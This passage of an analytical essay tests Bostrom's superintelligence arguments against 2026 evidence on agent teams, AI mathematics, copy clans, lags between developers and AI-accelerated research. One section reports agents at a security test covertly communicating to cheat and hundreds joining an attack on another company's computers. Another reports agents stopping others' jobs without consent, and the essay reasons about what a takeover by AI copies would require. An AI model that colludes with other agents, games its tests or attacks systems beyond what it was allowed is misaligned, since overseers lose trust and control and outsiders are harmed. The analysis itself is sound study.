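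The table gives the single agent's success rate on each kind of task and the relative change with the best and worst team structures. For financial analysis, for example, the best structure raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
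| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks divide easily because one agent can read the news about a company while another studies its official filings, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. The Minecraft tasks don't divide. A single agent can make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and completing the craft. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, so it used much of its budget on messages. Kim and colleagues gave the financial and Minecraft tasks almost equal scores for complexity, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why teams did so well on the financial tasks and so badly on the Minecraft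 ones.

These results support Bostrom's prediction about numbers, but they come from tests with a fixed computing budget. Each member of a four-agent team had only about a quarter of the single agent's computing power, whereas a growing collective would normally get more hardware for its new members. The losses on Minecraft therefore show how much performance fell when a fixed amount of computation was split among agents, but don't establish that adding agents with their own computers would make a group worse.

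Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This may explain their small losses on software repair, where most of the models were already above that level. The threshold is approximate, because the statistical model behind it explains less than half of the variation in performance. If it holds for newer models, teams will become less useful on existing tasks as models improve in quality, and developers will benefit from them only on harder tasks.

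Larger teams have other drawbacks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents processed while developing applications. The amount per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams as coordination took more of their effort. This result concerns the cost of running agents, so a company that cared enough about finishing quickly might still pay for a larger team.

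### Repeated attempts and longer thinking

Copies don't have to divide a problem, because each of them can attempt the whole of it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of success and a thousand make success almost certain. When p is one in a billion, even 10,000 attempts give a chance of one in 100,000. More attempts can therefore make an occasional success reliable, but they help much less with a problem the model almost never solves. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, in which case their attempts are not independent and the formula overestimates the chance of success.

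Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. In mathematics this can be easy, because a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Many wrong proofs do little harm if the checker rejects them and accepts a correct one. Voting can sometimes identify the successful attempt too. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of five reached 89 per cent on a test of short programming exercises. On longer tasks, however, an agent's early mistakes affect everything it does afterwards, and a vote at the end may not correct them.

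The most impressive use of many AI agents together so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it could, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. If all 10,000 had run throughout, they would have done about a century of continuous work.

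The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. They evidently worked mostly alone. OpenAI's staff did some of the coordination by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem, encouraging them to try different approaches, and later using another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

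OpenAI did not report how a smaller team would have done on the same problem. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem in about 50 hours, and OpenAI staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method built the breakdown from an infinite series of layers, but the combined force on the fluid was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the problem. The agents overcame this last obstacle but did not have to invent the general approach.

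Evidence about longer thinking has a similar weakness. In 2025, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that one of the company's models had thought for seconds, a later system for minutes and the newest for hours, according to The Decoder. The newest was also much better at mathematics. But the models differed in training as well as thinking time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first model would have improved by thinking for hours.

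### Whether the 2026 mathematics shows better thinking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding slightly better approximate answers than a standard method does is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years.

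Proofs in this field often use a code, a way of writing a proposed solution with so much repetition that a checker can find errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than using either of the standard codes she would have expected. The new code is probably the best evidence so far that an AI can have an important idea that the leading human experts have missed.

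It is weaker evidence for a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, but she blamed bad writing, missing explanations and irrelevant citations. A badly written proof can be hard to follow even if its ideas are simple. She also thought a proof using a more natural code might still exist. By the end of October, she had given a talk on the proof, which Aaronson (2026) shared in *Podcast about the Topic*. She could therefore understand the proof well enough to explain it, which a chimpanzee could not do with human mathematics.

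People were also making progress in the same field. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Their result makes the AI look less like a mind entirely beyond human reach, though it doesn't show that people were about to prove the conjecture.

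The Jacobian conjecture is a clearer case, because mathematicians soon understood why the AI's answer worked. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if such a map can be reversed within every small region, in a particular algebraic sense, it can be reversed everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited an AI system, Claude Fable, with work that led to the counterexample, and Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

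Terence Tao explained why the map was so surprising in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. He calculated that a map of this size would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, with only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three polynomials. He concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. A rough calculation supports him. If each coefficient could be any whole number from −10 to 10, there would be about 10^476 maps to try, far too many for any computer.

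Instead of searching by brute force, a mathematician can look for maps with a useful structure and ignore nearly all the others. The counterexample has such a structure. It comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different starting points lead to the same cubic. This makes it impossible to reverse the map everywhere. Within a small region, however, the root from the linear factor stays away from the other two, so one can always tell which it is.

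The difficult part was finding a slice of this space that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify that the slice works, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He could still explain the construction with fairly elementary algebra the day after the announcement. The AI had combined existing ideas in a way that people had missed.

Breadth of knowledge might account for many discoveries of this kind. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Few people are experts in two distant fields, so people usually depend on chance conversations to connect them. A model trained on both fields can make the connection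 by itself. In this respect it is like a collective of specialists who never have trouble understanding each other.

Some results depend more obviously on speed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 27 years of full-time work. The length shows how much output the proof required, but not how many new ideas it needed.

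Knowing how many problems an AI system failed to solve would help to distinguish insight from extensive search. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results, for less than $2,000 each, on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved ten out of twelve, its model was reliably better than the experts at such problems, but if it solved ten out of ten thousand, it may have benefited mainly from being able to try so many.

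Brown acknowledged at the time that the model had failed on other major problems. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he also said it was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. The new code in the Unique Games proof came two months later and may be a step toward that kind of work.

Together, these results make it hard to deny that AI can have original mathematical ideas. An AI that thinks roughly as well as an excellent mathematician, but much faster and with much wider knowledge, would explain them at least as well as one with concepts that people cannot grasp. The difference matters less to Bostrom's argument in mathematics than it might elsewhere, because speed and breadth were enough to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

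### Judging what cannot be checked

Other kinds of work have no equivalent of Lean. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

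Someone guessing on only 92 pairs would often score anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, so the small differences between models mean little. The experts' choices are also opinions about which research is promising and could be wrong. But the newer models' scores show no sign that progress in mathematics had improved their judgement of research.

This weakness limits how far numbers can replace quality. If a team of 10,000 agents produces 10,000 research proposals, it still has to pick one, and it may pick badly. An AI choosing among plans for gaining political power would have the same problem. It could not attempt thousands of takeovers and keep the one that worked, because the first failure would alert its opponents. Bostrom's suggestion that a collective might be economically powerful but bad at strategy therefore looks plausible for systems like those of 2026.

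Poor judgement would matter less in research where experiments need few resources and results are easy to measure, because an AI could test many ideas instead of choosing between them in advance. Much of the work of making AI more efficient may be like this, so models could speed up their own development before they became good at strategy.

### An experiment that could separate the three forms

OpenAI used a new model, a huge team, days of work and human advice to get its result on fluids, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A better experiment would change one of them at a time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* sensibly proposes starting with a list of open problems chosen in advance and counting every failure. Researchers could give the problems to an older model and compare its results under the following conditions.

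| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One copy of the older model, with a fixed amount of thinking | The starting point |
| One copy that thinks 100 times as long | Speed |
| 100 copies that work separately | Repeated attempts |
| 100 copies that can communicate | Collective ability |
| One copy of a newer model, with the original amount of thinking | Quality |

The list would need problems that divide into parts, problems with long chains of dependent steps, and problems that seem to require a new idea. People could not give hints after the experiment began.

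Suppose one copy of the older model solves 2 per cent of the problems. If it has a 2 per cent chance on every problem, 100 independent copies will solve about 87 per cent of them. But if it always solves the same 2 per cent and never the others, 100 copies will still solve only 2 per cent. The average for a single attempt is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers would have to measure how the success rate changed as they added copies or thinking time.

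If the older model stopped improving with more time and more copies, and a single copy of the newer model solved many of the remaining problems, the newer model would have an advantage in quality that the tested amounts of speed and numbers could not replace. This would not prove that a million copies of the older model would fail. Because a newer model usually has more knowledge as well as better reasoning, researchers would have to choose problems for which both models had the relevant knowledge.

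### The copy clan

Large numbers of AI copies are more dangerous if they act as one agent, as they would in Bostrom's copy clan (pp. 60–61). He defines the clan as having a common goal, so only experiments can show whether copies of a real AI would form such a clan.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same programming task either to a single agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. All nine shared a goal, and none had instructions to act against the others.

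One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test than the single agent's program did, a difference of 59 percentage points.

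In the other programming task, the agents built a system that recommends news articles and had to balance attracting readers against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models here, at 3 points. The behaviour of a team of copies is therefore hard to predict from how the model behaves alone, or even from how the team behaves on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. The AI that labelled the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a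 quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

The programmers in these teams could not message each other, and each had instructions to complete one part of the program. The experiment shows that sharing a model and a stated goal is not enough to make a team decide as one copy would, though it leaves open whether copies could act as one under other conditions.

Teams can still get more done. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of twelve consulting and software tasks, found that teams met business goals better than a single agent but behaved less ethically. A copy clan could likewise be more capable than one of its members and still pursue something no member would have chosen alone.

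Similarity between agents can make coordination harder. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents each had a job to run, with room for six jobs in one place and two in another. In one version, where all the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place in all 24 trials, so only six of a possible eight jobs ran. Each choice made sense by itself, but the agents were identical and had the same information, so they had no reason to choose differently.

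One remedy is to give each agent a private random number and send those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller place. If all the others chose the larger one, about 7.4 jobs would run on average. A copy clan could adopt such a rule very easily, but only after noticing that it needed one.

### Copies that serve different people

Copies with different owners have more serious problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for several people with a team of agents, one for each person. In each of the 77 scenarios, people had to share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments.

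In the budget scenarios, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, and a team whose members could message each other achieved 30 per cent. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. On average, between two and three agents acted in a team of four, but fewer than two did in a team of sixteen.

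Agents running on OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen models stopped or reduced another agent's jobs without its consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did so. The agents involved were copies of the same model, so similarity by itself did not make them allies. This partly supports Drexler's view that AI services with different owners would not automatically combine into one agent. However, the tests involved ordinary office work with small stakes, and the agents had little to gain from joining forces against the people they served.

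Bostrom imagined a copy clan whose members regularly combine their memories, but agents in these studies could share information only through messages, notes and files. In the clinic scenarios, when a patient's details arrived in several separate calls, a team running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 57 per cent of cases and a single agent in 93 per cent. When all the details arrived in one call, the team succeeded in 93 per cent and the single agent in 97 per cent. For that model, a copy clan's shared memory might have removed most of the gap between the team and the single agent.

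For Opus 5 it would have helped less. In 57 per cent of the scattered-detail cases that its teams failed, the agent responsible already had all the information it needed but still did not book the patient in time. Clearer instructions helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent. In the study of sepsis programs, an agent responsible for safety and a written statement of the safety requirements likewise brought teams back to the standard of a single agent.

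The current lack of unity among copies is weak protection against a hostile AI, because such simple changes can make them work together. The AI could write the instructions itself and put one copy in charge.

### Cooperation without permission

Agents have also cooperated when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately during a test of computer-security skills at OpenAI found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on another company's computers.

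This is much better evidence of spontaneous cooperation than the planned experiments, because nobody had organised the agents into a team. It also involved far more agents. But if all the attackers came from the group exchanging messages, about 500 members of that group did not take part. A single agent with 1,200 bodies would have used them all unless it had a reason to hold some back.

The incident does not show that the agents shared a final goal. They all faced the same kind of test and could benefit from the same tricks, so they had reason to help each other even if each cared only about its own score. An investigation after the event also cannot show what the agents would have done if they had been unable to communicate.

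Agents may have cooperated much better when cheating on a test than when sharing a computing budget because a trick for cheating is still useful to the agent that found it after a thousand others have learned it, while computing used by one agent is no longer available to the rest. If this explanation is right, copies will find it easiest to cooperate where they can simply pass on what they learn, as in research or hacking, and harder where some of them have to give way to others.

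A takeover would require the copies to share discoveries, but it would also require some of them to abandon their own tasks, accept being switched off or wait while others acted. Researchers could test whether copies would make such sacrifices by giving them separate tasks for several weeks and then offering them a common benefit that most could obtain only by letting their own task fail. Copies that all accepted the sacrifice would be much closer to Bostrom's copy clan than any group in the experiments so far.

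## How large the leads between AI developers are

A clan of AI copies that cooperated perfectly could still take over only if its opponents had nothing comparable. Bostrom expected the leading project to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Measurements from 2026 put the largest American companies roughly one to three months apart. The best Chinese and open-weight models are about four to ten months behind them. (A developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.)

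### Measuring the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 has 150 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dividing the difference between two models' scores by that rate gives roughly how many months one lags behind the other. The table shows these lags for six models from early 2026, based on Epoch AI's published scores.

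| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | 158.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 156.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | 156.2 | 1.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 155.1 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 20 April | 151.6 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 7 April | 149.9 | 7.1 |

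The order of the first four is uncertain because GPT-5.5's true score could plausibly lie between 155 and 166, a range that includes the scores of all the American models in the table. Google's model came out two months before OpenAI's. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again.

The gap between countries is clearer, though estimates of its size differ. Epoch AI finds that American companies have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to fourteen. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), calls the gap "effectively closed" and puts the lead of Anthropic's best model in March at 2.7 per cent. But a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. Kimi K2.6 scored only 4 per cent below GPT-5.5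 on Epoch's index, which at 14 points a year is nearly six months.

Even a lag in months depends on how one measures it. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured how much earlier a closed model had reached the level of each leading open-weight model. The average since January was four months, up from three in October 2025. They also found that the open models were 8 points behind the frontier, so at 14 points a year the open models would need almost seven months to reach the frontier's current level. Both figures can be right if the frontier had recently been rising faster than usual.

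The same problem affects *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index. It found that open models' lag behind closed ones fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But according to a copy of the page, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

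Public tests probably understate how far trailing developers are behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by four to six months on nine public tests but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to announce. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 test results, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 12 on which the model beat Claude Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. These results are impressive for an open-weight model, but Moonshot sells it and reported them itself.

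For a takeover, a lead in computer security matters more than an average lead across many subjects. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in computer security. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a study in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes that users of the Firefox browser had not yet received into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

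### Models that nobody outside has seen

These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but companies also have better, unreleased ones. Suppose the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, while the second company releases each model as soon as it is ready. A public lag of six weeks would then mean a real lag of four and a half months. If both companies hold models back for three months, the real lag equals the public one.

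Little public evidence exists about which case is closer to the truth. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, so outside comparison is possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment, dprkay found that two unreleased models on a chart of Anthropic's models had the same dates as public ones. The scores in each pair differed by about 1.6 points, or three weeks of progress at the company's recent pace. But dprkay took each pair to be versions of a single underlying model, and such differences don't measure how far ahead an entirely new model might be.

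### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A short lead could become a large gap in ability if AI progress started to speed up further progress. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this in internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

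The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

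In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

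METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

These figures allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's crossover, where AI's share of the work would pass half. If Anthropic makes two units of progress in the time it used to take to make one, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra unit, its share of current progress is 0.8 out of 2 units, or 40 per cent. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times, which would put AI's share at about 18 per cent or 53 per cent respectively, the latter just past crossover.

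This calculation leaves out any help that AI gave before October 2025, so it may underestimate the share. It also covers only tasks with clear answers, and it adds human and AI work as separate amounts even though each makes the other more valuable.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely between types of job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those writing the complex code that runs finished models.

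The amount of work AI does is less informative. In a September post also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI counted 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human research. But people still chose the company's priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. As agents take over the easy work, the company expects the remaining work and the supply of computers to limit progress more. AI does not seem to do most of the improving at OpenAI, though the company might be moving towards that quickly.

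One measurement suggests a much larger acceleration. OpenAI tested how well 13 of its models predicted text from its own code, which the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding four years. Better prediction usually makes a model more useful, but nobody knows by how much, and research may not have sped up by the same factor.

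There is good evidence for a feedback loop, but little to suggest that only one company has one. Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to have sped up in 2026. Both also sell models that help with research, so competitors can use them too, much as Hanson expected. Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of what makes Anthropic faster is evidently still secret, or at least the company thinks so.

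### What a six-month lag is worth

METR's time horizon is one way to turn a lag into a difference in ability. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update in early 2026, put recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

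The table converts lags into ratios between the leader's horizon and the follower's, assuming steady doubling.

| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 7 months | Factor if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months, typical of the top American companies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months, the average for open-weight models | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 months, the average for Chinese models | 2.0 | 3.8 |
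| 14 months, the longest Chinese lag | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Faster progress has therefore widened the gap in time horizon that the same lag produces. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, about the highest METR has measured for a public model, a follower six months behind would have a horizon of eight and a half hours. With the older doubling time, the follower's horizon would be about 15 hours.

But the 3.2-fold difference in horizon does not measure how much more powerful the leader's AI is. Both models would usually complete a one-hour task and fail at one that takes a year, so the leader's advantage is mostly in tasks between those lengths. The advantage is small if few valuable tasks fall there, but it could be enormous if one of them is designing a better AI.

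Equal ratios also don't represent equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Lewis (2026) makes a philosophical version of this argument in *General capability*, arguing that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, don't have units of constant size. Such measures can rank models, but they cannot establish how much better one is than another.

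The individual estimates are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is twelve times the bottom, so this test could not reliably distinguish the leader from a rival six months behind. The growth rate is more dependable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that kind would affect leader and follower alike, so it would largely cancel in the ratio of their horizons.

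The ratio between two models' time horizons may be smaller on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If every model fell short by the same factor, the ratio between two of them would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied, and with slower growth, the same lag in months produces a smaller ratio.

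These ratios barely reflect some skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. If two companies' models both fail completely at a task, a six-month lead gives the leader no advantage in it. The same may be true of strategy for now, because it also requires judgement about things that are hard to check.

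Power also depends on the resources an AI has. A company with somewhat worse models but three times as many computers can run more copies and more experiments. The ratio between two models' abilities also doesn't measure armies or control over factories.

### Governments and the leading project

A government could enlarge or destroy a company's lead. Bostrom thought states would probably nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff (pp. 84–85). A powerful state might also try to take over a foreign project by theft, bribery or force, or destroy it if that failed. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were paying attention to AI projects, but he expected them to start once respected scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near. Agencies could track a few well-funded projects, but finding every small one would be much harder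 because AI research needed only a personal computer.

Small projects have mattered less than Bostrom feared, since the most capable models need huge data centres that are hard to hide. The warnings he expected from scientists have come too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

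The US government's interventions have so far fallen well short of nationalising an AI developer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order from June that sets up voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. These measures support Bostrom's expectation that states would intervene, but they mainly concern the release of models. A company that cannot sell a model may still be able to use it for research, in which case its actual lead grows during a delay while its publicly available models make that lead look smaller.

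Pauses in development shorten a lead more directly. After its agents attacked another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A complete two-week halt would use up a third of a six-week lead. OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks, because its other research continued.

Nationalisation could have the opposite effect. If the United States merged its leading companies, the nearest rival would probably be Chinese, and the combined project's lead would be closer to seven months than to six weeks. It would also have all the companies' secrets and computers. Such a merger might do more than any discovery to create a dominant project, unless China responded by merging its own companies or by theft.

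### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) argues that AI could accelerate economic growth enough for a leading country to end up with most of the world's output without attacking its rivals.

A fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in output only if growth accelerates. When two economies follow the same path seven months apart and output doubles every year, the leader always produces 1.5 times as much as the follower, which is 60 per cent of their combined output. If growth speeds up until output doubles every month, and the follower stays seven months behind, the leader comes to produce 128 times as much, which is more than 99 per cent of the total. No economy has come close to growing that fast, and one that did would need machines that could build factories and power stations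 extremely quickly. The follower could also buy or copy the leader's technology as the gap widened, and it would have more to gain from doing so the further behind it fell.

A lead in invention can also matter less if a rival adopts the technology faster. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Mitre and Predd (2025) take seriously the chance that AI gives someone a decisive new weapon. But they observe that breakthroughs have rarely settled the balance of power at once, and that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than having it first. A country seven months behind in AI could still gain the advantage if it were quicker to use AI in its factories and armed forces. That becomes less likely if AI itself can do most of the work of adoption.

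### Signs of a runaway leader or a close pack

The most informative sign would be whether lags shrink in calendar time as progress accelerates. By Kokotajlo's corrected argument, doubling the speed of everyone's research should cut a six-week lag to three weeks. If the lag stayed at six weeks, that would mean the leader was keeping more secrets than before and the gap in ability was growing. The average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, which slightly favours the leaders, but estimates from different ways of measuring the lag differ by well over a month.

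A difference in acceleration between companies would be more worrying. If AI made the leader's research three times as fast and its rival's only one and a half times as fast, then in one year the leader would make three years of progress at the old speed and the rival would make one and a half. The rival would need another year to reach the point the leader had already reached. METR has published an estimate of this speedup only for Anthropic, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether such a difference exists.

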